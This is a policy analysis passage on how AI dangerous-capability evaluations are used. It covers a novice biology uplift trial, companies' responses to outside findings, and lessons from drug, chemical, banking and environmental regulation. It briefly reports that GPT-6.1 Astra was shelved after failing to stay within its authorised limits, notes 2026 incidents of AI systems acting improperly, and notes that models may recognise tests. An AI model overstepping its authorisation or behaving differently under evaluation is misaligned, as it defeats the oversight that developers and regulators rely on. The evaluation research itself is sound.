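Other results from the trial were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

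According to the participants' records, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, which may be why they didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

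Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The second is that the participants used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. If poor use was the main problem, the uplift could grow just because people get better at using AI. However, people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

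### Why the trial neither proves nor excludes uplift

The tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Only about 6% succeeded, so the trial was too small to detect anything except a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

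The problem is worse when success is rarer. If the novices succeeded at the rates in the five-stage example above, about half of trials this size would end with no successes in either group, even though the model tripled the chance of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which under the model has a 95% probability of containing the true value, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had chosen beforehand, but several versions of the model gave broadly similar estimates.

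The interval includes both 1 and 2, so the trial doesn't prove that the models helped, but it also doesn't rule out a doubling, which an official might consider unacceptable. The trial makes a tenfold effect look very unlikely for these people, models and tasks. That is useful because some people who worry about novices assume an effect of that size.

The trial also didn't require participants to obtain restricted materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. These steps make a real attack harder than the trial, but AI could also be more useful for some of them. For example, two of Anthropic's automated tests cover planning how to acquire a pathogen, which the trial didn't test.

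The results can't be applied to the models of 2026 either. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the newest of these models was six months old. Models' scores on virology tests have risen since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. One weakness they observed was errors in analysing DNA sequences, and they mention newer biology tools that make fewer of these errors.

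Participants in the trial used both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so the results can help reassess the extra protections that Anthropic and OpenAI applied to those models in 2025. The results suggest that the benchmarks made the models look more useful to novices than they were. But the companies' caution still seems reasonable, because even the trial's results wouldn't have let them rule out a doubling.

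### How companies respond to outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often companies publicly act on findings that look serious by their own published standards. Companies have less excuse for ignoring these findings than for ignoring a doubtful test, which they might reasonably do.

Researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models. The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

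The study then looked for cases where the company had publicly described a specific, proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. It found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. It documents some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154 findings, then 102 of the 179, or 57%, would have led to a change. Quiet fixes are plausible because much outside testing happens before release, when a fix may leave no public trace. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute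 told NPR that testing leads to fixes and then to more testing before the company decides whether to release the model.

The study also covers only findings by outsiders. Developers may take their own results more seriously because they chose the tests and thresholds. Whether a response was "proportionate" is partly a matter of judgement.

Still, the study gives a good indication of how rarely outsiders can verify a response. If officials can't tell whether a developer quietly fixed a problem or did nothing, they can't tell whether legally mandated testing is working. The Belfer Center researchers compare evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes.

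### OpenAI's decisions on two Astra models

In September 2026, OpenAI made two decisions that suggest test results can matter a great deal. In *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above the High level it had applied to earlier models. Two days later, it began releasing the model with restrictions. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

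Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

For GPT-6 Astra, the capability assessment didn't stop the release but did affect who could use which abilities, which is how a capability threshold is supposed to work. The decision on GPT-6.1 was more drastic, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous-capability tests because the reported problem was the model's behavior, not its capability. A model can become less likely to stay within its limits without becoming more capable.

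The test results may not have been the only reason for either decision. NPR describes a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers didn't expect, and such incidents give a company other reasons to be careful. Another developer with the same results could have released both models without restrictions, unless its own framework prevented it.

OpenAI has since published a model report for a successor, GPT-6.2, so it did not abandon the Astra line. The best evidence on whether the delay achieved anything would be GPT-6.2's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, run the same way.

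### Access for evaluators is not yet evidence

After the incidents of 2026, several companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. The title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, sums up the main objection to treating these promises as a solution. Brookings asks how to make the results useful once evaluators have access. An evaluator may see everything in a company and still produce nothing outsiders can rely on, for instance because it is too close to the company, can't publish what it found, or looked only where the company suggested.

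AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. It says no AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Gray Swan, which sells security products to companies it ranks, might struggle to meet the condition on other business. The letter says companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. It also calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access.

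The right to publish is probably the most important of these conditions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw from an assessment, might persuade more companies to take part but would also let them block bad findings. If ten companies are assessed and the four that do badly withdraw, the public sees only six reassuring reports. Each report could be accurate, but together they would make the industry look safer than it is.

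METR avoided this problem in its Frontier Risk Report because the four participating companies let it publish without their approval. METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with a guarantee that developers can't block publication. Detailed reports take more work and are more likely to reveal vulnerabilities or trade secrets, but readers can use them to judge whether the company's proposed fixes are adequate.

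Companies are starting to provide the access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good choices and welcomes the voluntary step, but notes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged in September. OpenAI says they fulfill the weaker White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible.

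Apollo Research also warns that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Evaluators with employee-like access could at least observe that influence. For example, they could see whether a worrying result reached the people who approve a release, and whether the company had made a quiet fix of the kind the Belfer study can't count.

### What an imperfect test is worth

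These problems do not make the tests worthless. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* argues that people can go wrong by trusting evaluations or by ignoring them, and that some evaluations are useful even though all are wrong. People who ignored test results have repeatedly predicted that AI would fail at a task shortly before it succeeded.

A flawed test's usefulness depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also half of the harmless ones. A flagged model then has only about a 17% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% before the test. That is far from proof, but it may justify a more expensive study or temporary safeguards. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to about 2%, which is reassuring.

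Now suppose the test catches only 60% of dangerous models, because elicitation is weak or some models recognise the test. After a clean result, the chance of danger is still about 8%, barely lower than before the test. A company with cheap safeguards can tolerate many false alarms, but a clean result from a test that often misses danger gives it almost no reason to go without safeguards. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that virology benchmarks exaggerate what novices can do with a model, which is the safer kind of mistake, but it can't show how often such tests miss a danger.

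Published results also put pressure on companies to explain themselves. OpenAI's claim in 2025 that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices drew criticism because readers could compare it with the scores in the same report. Even a test that measures danger poorly can create this pressure, since a company that dismisses an alarming score has to give a reason, which experts can examine. But the pressure is only useful if someone can insist on a better answer when the first one is poor.

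## The record of regimes in which firms use their own methods

For decades, lawmakers in other fields have made organisations assess their own risks. Officials in those fields have had to use assessments that many organisations produced separately, and researchers have measured how well this worked for construction projects, chemicals and bank loans. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that risk-assessment techniques from similar industries aren't appropriate for AI, because advanced models are unusually flexible and change often and unpredictably. That is a fair objection to borrowing the techniques, but the studies discussed here are about how well officials could use the assessments. The table shows how each system operated when the researchers studied it.

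| System | Who assesses | What the rules prescribe | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental impact assessment | The federal agency that builds, funds or permits a project | The steps, such as considering alternatives and answering public comments, but no method of prediction | To the public, with a national file of the most detailed statements |
| EU chemical registration (REACH) | The companies that make or import the chemical | A list of tests that grows with the tonnage, and rules for using substitutes | To a central agency, in a standard file format |
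| Banks' internal risk models | The bank, with its supervisor's permission | The formula for capital, but the bank estimates what goes into it | To the supervisor, with summaries for the public |

### Environmental impact assessment

The US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in January 1970, requires the agency in charge of a project to write an environmental impact statement if the project is likely to have significant effects. The statement must forecast those effects. A company that needs a permit may supply the analysis or pay a contractor for it, but the agency remains responsible for the content. GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that no single agency can enforce the Act, which may be why people who think a statement is inadequate often go to court.

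Only a handful of studies have checked such forecasts against what happened, according to EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners. Paul Culhane describes one of them in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). His team found 1,105 forecasts in 29 American impact statements from the 1970s, on projects such as dams, highways and power stations. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts included a number, and only one included a numerical probability.

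The team then tried to find out what had happened for 239 of the forecast effects. It had adequate numerical data for only 53% of them, and otherwise relied on interviews, documents and simple checks of whether an agency had done something. Culhane sorted the results into four ranks:

| How the forecast compared with the outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
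| Not shown to be wrong, mostly because the forecast was vague | 85 | 36% |
| Somewhat inaccurate, for instance too high or too low | 65 | 27% |
| Inconsistent, or a harmful effect that the agency missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

Of the forecasts, 8% were clearly wrong and 29% were clearly right, so a defender of the system could cite the first figure and a critic the second. The vague forecasts make both claims possible. For example, a statement on a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, forecast that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils, which would have been consistent with enrolment falling or doubling.

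A definite forecast can be wrong. The statement for a housing development next to a police firing range in Virginia said there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting the range. In April 1983, a few dozen bullets from a military police unit hit several houses and yards.

Culhane had planned to pool the forecasts in one statistical model, but abandoned the plan because the 239 effects were of 103 different types, in 53 different units, and few forecasts had the before-and-after numbers the model required. His team rated the forecasts one at a time instead. An analyst who tries to pool five developers' biology results today will face a similar difficulty, although the range of subjects is narrower.

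Agencies were much better at keeping promises than at making predictions. The sample included 35 measures that agencies had said they would take to limit damage, and Culhane concluded that they generally took them. This is mildly encouraging for the American state laws on AI, which mainly require a developer to do what it promises in its framework. But an agency can keep all its promises and still have misjudged the project's effects.

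Two later studies left out forecasts that were too vague to test. *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) reported an average accuracy of 44% for important, numerical and testable predictions, with a standard error of 5 points. Accuracy averaged 33% where the damage was worse than predicted and 53% elsewhere. In Britain, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. The researchers could check 488 and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly so.

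The Australian study measured how accurate each prediction was, while the British one counted how many were good enough, so these figures don't mean that British forecasters were better than Australian ones. The British rate also falls to 44% if the total includes predictions that nobody could check.

By 2014, after more than forty years of assessments, the US government still had no complete count of them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept a national file of full impact statements, but these made up less than 1% of assessments under the Act. Many agencies didn't routinely count shorter assessments or record what any assessment cost. For 2009, the EPA counted 455 full statements, while a professional association using the EPA's data counted 499. GAO found that information on benefits was largely qualitative, such as reports that an assessment had uncovered a design problem early.

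Reformers have since concentrated on speed and access. Congress added page limits and deadlines to the Act in 2023. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, has been gathering old documents from many agencies into a searchable public collection called NEPATEC. This makes it much easier to find out what agencies predicted, but not what happened afterwards if nobody measured it.

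AI developers could avoid vague forecasts fairly easily. A statement that a model is "on the cusp" of helping novices is about as hard to refute as the one about school capacity. A developer could instead forecast that its next model will score between 60% and 70% on a named test by a given date, which readers could check. If developers filed these forecasts in one place from the start, nobody would have to reconstruct the record decades later.

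Forecasts about catastrophic harm would still be much harder to check than forecasts about the water behind a dam, so developers can learn mainly by checking forecasts of intermediate outcomes, such as test scores, uplift in trials and real cyber incidents.

Critics could also comment earlier under the Act than they usually can on AI models. Culhane did not conclude from his results that the system had simply failed, because the Act had opened agencies' decisions to public and expert scrutiny, whatever the quality of the numbers. According to GAO, agencies had to publish a draft statement, invite comments and respond to the substantive ones before finishing it. An AI developer usually publishes its model report with the model, so critics can influence only the next release.

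### Chemical registration in the European Union

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The company must show in a dossier, held by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), that people can use the substance safely. Above 1,000 tonnes a year, the dossier must cover long-term toxicity and effects on reproduction, among other things, normally with studies that follow recognised test guidelines. Companies that register the same substance are supposed to share their data.

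The law also lets a company skip a standard test if it gives a good reason. It can argue that people will hardly be exposed to the substance, or submit data on a similar chemical, a practice called read-across. This saves money and spares animals, but it also means that companies often don't run the tests the law sets as standard. Germany's institute for risk assessment (BfR, 2018) found that registrants departed from the standard test about 70% of the time, on average, for the requirements it examined.

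Because the dossiers use one file format, a small group of reviewers could go through nearly all the most important ones. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) screened 1,814 dossiers on substances above 1,000 tonnes. They found that 58% failed at least one requirement and only one dossier met them all. They could not reach a conclusion on another 42%, usually because the company had used a substitute or an exemption that needed closer study.

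These results make the dossiers look worse than they were, because the reviewers checked eight requirements and failed any dossier that missed one. If each requirement had an independent 10% chance of failure, about 57% of dossiers would fail (1 − 0.9^8). Most of the failing dossiers had problems with one or two requirements. Springer and colleagues admit that their rule may seem conservative, but defend it because the requirements cover standard safety data on chemicals that companies sell in very large quantities.

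The German reviewers later reported the average result for each requirement, which is easier to interpret. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020), the third part of the project, gives the final figures for smaller quantities.

| Review | Quantity per year | What the percentages count | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, 2015 | 1,000 tonnes or more | Whole dossiers | 58% | 42% |
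| BfR, 2018, before the work was complete | 1,000 tonnes or more | Results per requirement, on average | 32% | About 37% |
| Oertel and colleagues, 2020 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Results per requirement, on average | At least 24% | 31% |

A closer look at the undecided cases raised both the share of entries found inadequate and the share found adequate. In the first screening, between 3% and 28% of entries failed, depending on the requirement. Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017, *REACH Compliance*) then examined the substitutes and exemptions, and found that between 12% and 61% of entries lacked essential information or needed correction. A quick check of whether the fields are filled in therefore misses many weak arguments and fails to credit some good ones.

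One of the most common reasons for failure was that the company had tested a material that didn't match the substance it was registering, and hadn't justified the difference. Another was that a study didn't follow an acceptable guideline. AI developers can make the first mistake when they test an early checkpoint and release a later one. They can also make something like a read-across argument when they claim that a new model is too similar to an older, safe one to need full testing, and somebody has to examine whether that claim is sound.

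Few officials were examining the chemical dossiers. The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of them. The head of the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, responded to the 2015 results by calling for more resources and for ECHA to stop accepting incomplete registrations. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising the 5% minimum to 20%, and the change became law in April 2020.

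ECHA has met its target for checking registrations. JD Supra reports that the agency checked about 15,000 between 2009 and 2023, or 21% of full registrations. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that ECHA made 214 more checks in 2025, which led to 208 requests for missing data. ChemLinked notes that ECHA looked particularly at dossiers with potential gaps, so the 97% ratio of requests to checks doesn't mean that 97% of all dossiers are deficient. ECHA also received 241 replies to current and earlier requests and judged 70% of them sufficient.

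The follow-up seems to have helped. ECHA's review of the five years to 2025 describes better dossiers, though many substances still await a full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that the review still lists poor data and late updates among the main obstacles. ECHA runs the checks it is reviewing, so its assessment is not the strongest evidence of improvement. The German reviews covered different groups of chemicals, so their rates don't show a trend.

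The useful part of REACH for AI is that outsiders could find the gaps. Culhane's team needed site visits and interviews to audit 29 projects, while the German team could apply the same decision rules to 1,814 dossiers because every company had filed the same kinds of information in the same places. Illinois's machine-readable summaries won't allow this without a common set of fields. REACH also shows that a format and a database don't make companies fill in the fields properly, so someone has to read the entries and be able to demand better ones.

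AI regulators have an easier job than chemical regulators in one respect, because a handful of developers release a few major models a year. An office with enough specialists could read every report instead of a 5% sample. But it would have to work much faster. Companies had to register their highest-volume chemicals by 2010, and the German reviewers published their first results in 2015. After five years a chemical is unchanged and probably still on sale, but an AI model will have been replaced several times, so a regulator would have to ask for missing information within weeks of receiving the report.

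Chemical regulators could also cite recognised guidelines when they rejected a study. The AI Office has no such guidelines for dangerous-capability evaluations, so a REACH-style check could show that a developer had described its test, but not that it was a good test.

### Banks' own risk models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The amount required depends on how risky the bank's assets are. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 of risk-weighted assets, and regulators compare the bank's capital with the total of these. Under standards set by the Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and supervisors, large banks may use their own models to estimate the inputs to the risk weights. For a loan, these are mainly the probability that the borrower will default and the share of the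 money the bank would then lose.

A supervisor has to approve a bank's risk model before the bank can use it, whereas no American state official approves an AI developer's tests. Even so, the bank has a reason to produce low risk estimates, because a lower risk weight lets it lend more with the same capital.

By the early 2010s, investors and supervisors had noticed that similar-looking banks reported very different average risk weights. Some banks might have held safer assets, in which case the system was working as intended, or their models might have rated the same assets as less risky. Published reports couldn't show which was true, because each bank assessed its own assets with its own model.

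In 2013, the Basel Committee separated differences in banks' methods from differences in their assets by giving banks the same assets to assess. For its report on credit risk that July, 32 large international banks estimated the risk of lending to a common set of governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but disagreed on how risky the borrowers were.

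The Committee calculated that this disagreement could move a bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12% in outlying cases, though most banks fell within a narrower range. A bank with €10 billion in capital would have €125 billion in risk-weighted assets at a ratio of 8% and about €83 billion at 12%. At the extremes, then, one method would produce a total 50% higher than another for the same assets.

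The Committee had reported on a similar exercise with trading portfolios in January 2013. For one diversified portfolio, banks' models produced capital requirements ranging from roughly €13 million to €34 million. In a second round that December, banks' results differed more for complicated positions than for simple ones.

The spread had several causes. Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks had little data for estimating how often defaults happen or how much they would lose. Modellers also made different choices, such as how many years of market history to use. Supervisors added to the variation by imposing extra requirements on some banks' models and not on others.

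The Committee also found that most of the variation in real banks' average risk weights, up to three quarters, reflected differences in what the banks held rather than how generously they modelled risk, though the differences in method were still serious. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI developers' test results.

In December 2017, the Committee agreed to stop banks from using their own estimates of losses on loans to large companies and other financial institutions, where the data were thin, and to set minimum values for some of the inputs banks could still estimate. It also set a floor that, once it applies in full, will keep a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what a standard method would give. If the bank's models give €50 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. EU supervisors now also run the identical-portfolio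 comparison regularly.

The reform kept internal models but restricted them most where experience gave the least guidance. That is a sensible principle for AI too, since evaluators have far more experience with cyberattacks than with AI-assisted biological weapons. The 72.5% floor works because regulators already had a crude but usable standard method from which to calculate it. It would be hard to copy for AI, where regulators have no standard score.

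### Giving AI developers the same model to test

The exercise is much easier to copy than the floor. An organiser, such as the AI Office or an industry body, would choose three or four models of different strength that anyone can download and run. Every developer would test all of them for one danger, such as help with virology, using its own questions, harness, elicitation and grading. Because the models would be the same, differences between the developers' results would come from their methods or from chance.

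The Basel design reverses the anchor-task design, in which every developer gives its own model the same tasks so that the models can be compared. The Basel design compares the testers, including the parts of their work that a shared task would remove. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to this when they ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but each company tested a different set of models.

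Suppose two developers test three reference models and then report on their own new ones:

| | Developer A's method | Developer B's method |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reference model | 10% | 20% |
| Middling reference model | 30% | 50% |
| Strong reference model | 50% | 70% |
| The developer's own new model | 60% | 70% |

Both methods put the reference models in the same order, as the banks did with their borrowers, but B's scores are always higher. In log-odds, the gaps are 0.81, 0.85 and 0.85, or 0.84 on average. Adding 0.84 to the log-odds of A's new model gives about 78% on B's method, so A's model looks more capable than B's, although A reported the lower score. If the gaps had been 0.1, 0.8 and 1.6, the organiser would have learned that no single correction can put these two tests on one scale.

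The exercise could have a second stage that requires no real model. The organiser would write one set of results for an imaginary model, including scores, human baselines and red-team opinions, and ask each developer whether the model had reached that developer's threshold for biological risk. If three developers answered yes and two answered no, the difference could only come from their thresholds and judgement. This would test how developers get from scores to a verdict, which is the step they explain worst in their model reports, and it would take each company perhaps a few days of staff time.

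Several things could go wrong with the first stage. A developer can probably get more out of its own models than out of an unfamiliar one, so the correction might not apply to its own results. Downloadable models may be weaker than the newest private ones, and a method that raises scores at 30% may affect them differently near 90%. Developers would also know they were in an exercise and might put in more or less effort than usual. The organiser could ask how many hours and how much computing the developer used on each reference model, and compare these with what it uses before a real release.

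Firms could also agree and all be wrong. If every bank underestimates how often governments default, their risk weights will match and all be too low. Banks can at least compare their estimates with actual defaults over many years, though defaults are rare among the safest borrowers. If all five developers used similar virology quizzes, they could agree closely about a reference model while misjudging how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. The organiser could reduce this problem by including a model already used in a human uplift study, if it was still available to run.

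The European and American laws don't require a developer to test anyone else's model, so the first exercise in which developers did this would have to be voluntary. Companies might take part if the organiser published the spread of results without naming them, and each developer would learn privately whether its own method was unusually lenient. A regulator would need the names, because a company with outlying results has little reason to change its method if nobody can identify it.

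## The record of regimes with common protocols

Regulators in other fields often leave firms less freedom by prescribing much of the test, requiring a plan beforehand, or running the test themselves. The table compares four such systems.

| System | What is the same for every firm | Who runs the test | Who sees the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | The duty to file a plan first and report the result against it | The drug company | The regulator |
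| Chemical safety tests | The laboratory method and the record-keeping | A laboratory, often one the company pays | Regulators, who can inspect the laboratory's records |
| US bank stress tests | The imagined recession and, in later years, the models | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve |
| Vehicle emissions tests | The driving pattern and the legal limit | The manufacturer, or a testing firm it pays | The approval authority, if it asks |

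Four conditions helped these systems work: the object tested didn't change afterward, there were many cases to learn from, the outcomes were observable, and there was a legal power to demand data.

### Drug trials

A drug company that wants approval for a medicine writes a protocol for each trial, setting out who takes part, what they receive and how the company will analyse the data. The protocol also names a primary outcome, the result used to judge whether the drug worked. In the United States, the company must register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it intends to use the trial in an application. Afterwards, it must report the results of the planned analysis and give the FDA the raw data so that the agency's statisticians can check the results.

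The plan matters because a trial measures many outcomes, and a company that could choose its main outcome afterwards would often have a success to report, even for a useless drug. If a trial of such a drug measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the evidence the FDA had with the evidence available to doctors. They searched for journal articles matching the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

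| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%). The FDA's files contained 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). Eleven of the articles were misleading. In each, the planned primary outcome had shown no significant benefit, but nine articles left it out and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result.

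Turner and colleagues also pooled the trials and found that the drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published benefit was about a third larger. The drugs still beat placebo in the complete record. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing results or journals had rejected them.

The FDA and the doctors were looking at the same trials, but only the FDA received all the results, so better protocols would not have closed this gap. Like the FDA, Europe's AI Office could receive full reports from developers while outside researchers work from summaries.

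### Whether registration and reporting duties helped

The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law required researchers to register many trials and report their results. According to *Registration of published randomized trials*, the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015.

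Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison for four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, journals reported seven accurately (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The journals exaggerated the newer drugs' average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones.

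Six of the newer trials never appeared in a journal, and five of those six were of one drug. Two others appeared only in a combined article, which departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out, and this made the combined result statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the same two trials using the planned method, they got an advantage of 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28. They think the new rules probably played a major role in the overall improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

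The change was larger in heart research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results might have claimed success in about half of them.

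This association doesn't prove that registration was the cause. None of the earlier trials had registered in advance and all of the later ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin found that the use of placebos had hardly changed, which rules out one alternative. They also mention the argument that few effective new drugs were in development.

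Compliance with the reporting duty depends on who has to comply. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs, which companies needed in order to sell the drugs. The share of these trials with results on the public registry rose from 10% before the 2007 law applied to 100% afterwards.

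DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found much lower compliance across all the trials the law covers. Of 4,209 trials with results due, 41% met the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. Large sponsors and drug companies complied more often than small sponsors and universities. The researchers attributed the poor compliance to weak enforcement.

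That weakness has lasted. In an internal analysis, FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them, and in March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the possible fine at $14,724 per study per day, which comes to about $5.4 million a year per trial. But by 2022 sponsors had run up more than $5 billion in uncollected fines, as Turner and colleagues noted. The most recent formal letters went to two companies in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

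Even when trial results are reported, the reports can conflict. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with articles in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of late-stage trials. Readers can at least notice these discrepancies when they have both versions. Reporting also can't make up for a badly designed trial, and the reporting duty sets no requirements for how a trial is designed or conducted (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*).

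A strong approval system also does not stop a company from hiding harm later. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying heart data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

Drug regulators have advantages that AI regulators lack. A drug company sells the same pill it tested, while an AI developer can change a model or its filters after release. Doctors in an antidepressant trial can also measure the symptoms of hundreds of patients within weeks, but nobody can run a trial whose outcome is a biological attack.

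Registering a test in advance doesn't depend on any of this, so AI developers could do it too. The main thing AI officials lack is the FDA's power to refuse to approve a drug when results are missing. No American state can refuse to approve a model.

### Chemical safety tests

In 1976, FDA inspectors began to uncover fraud at Industrial Bio-Test, a large laboratory in Illinois that tested chemicals and drugs for other companies. Regulators in several countries had relied on its work to approve products. The laboratory's staff had invented results and replaced dead animals with healthy ones without recording it. Auditors later found that most of the studies they examined were invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former laboratory officials.

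The FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which it finalised in 1978. A laboratory must write a plan for each study, put one named person in charge, keep the raw data and have a separate quality unit check the work. Government inspectors can then reconstruct what happened. The rules make fabrication harder but don't specify which experiments to run.

The OECD, a forum of mostly rich countries, publishes test guidelines that describe standard methods in detail. One method tests whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. It requires at least five strains of bacteria, at least five concentrations of the chemical, and a positive control, which is a substance already known to cause mutations. If the control produces no mutations, something is wrong with the test, and a negative result for the new chemical is not informative.

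AI evaluators could copy this with little effort. Before using a test to rule out an ability, they would run it on a model known to have that ability, perhaps one they had trained on the task. A low score would expose a broken harness or a faulty grading program, like the one in Every Eval Ever's records that graded empty text and gave a working model a zero.

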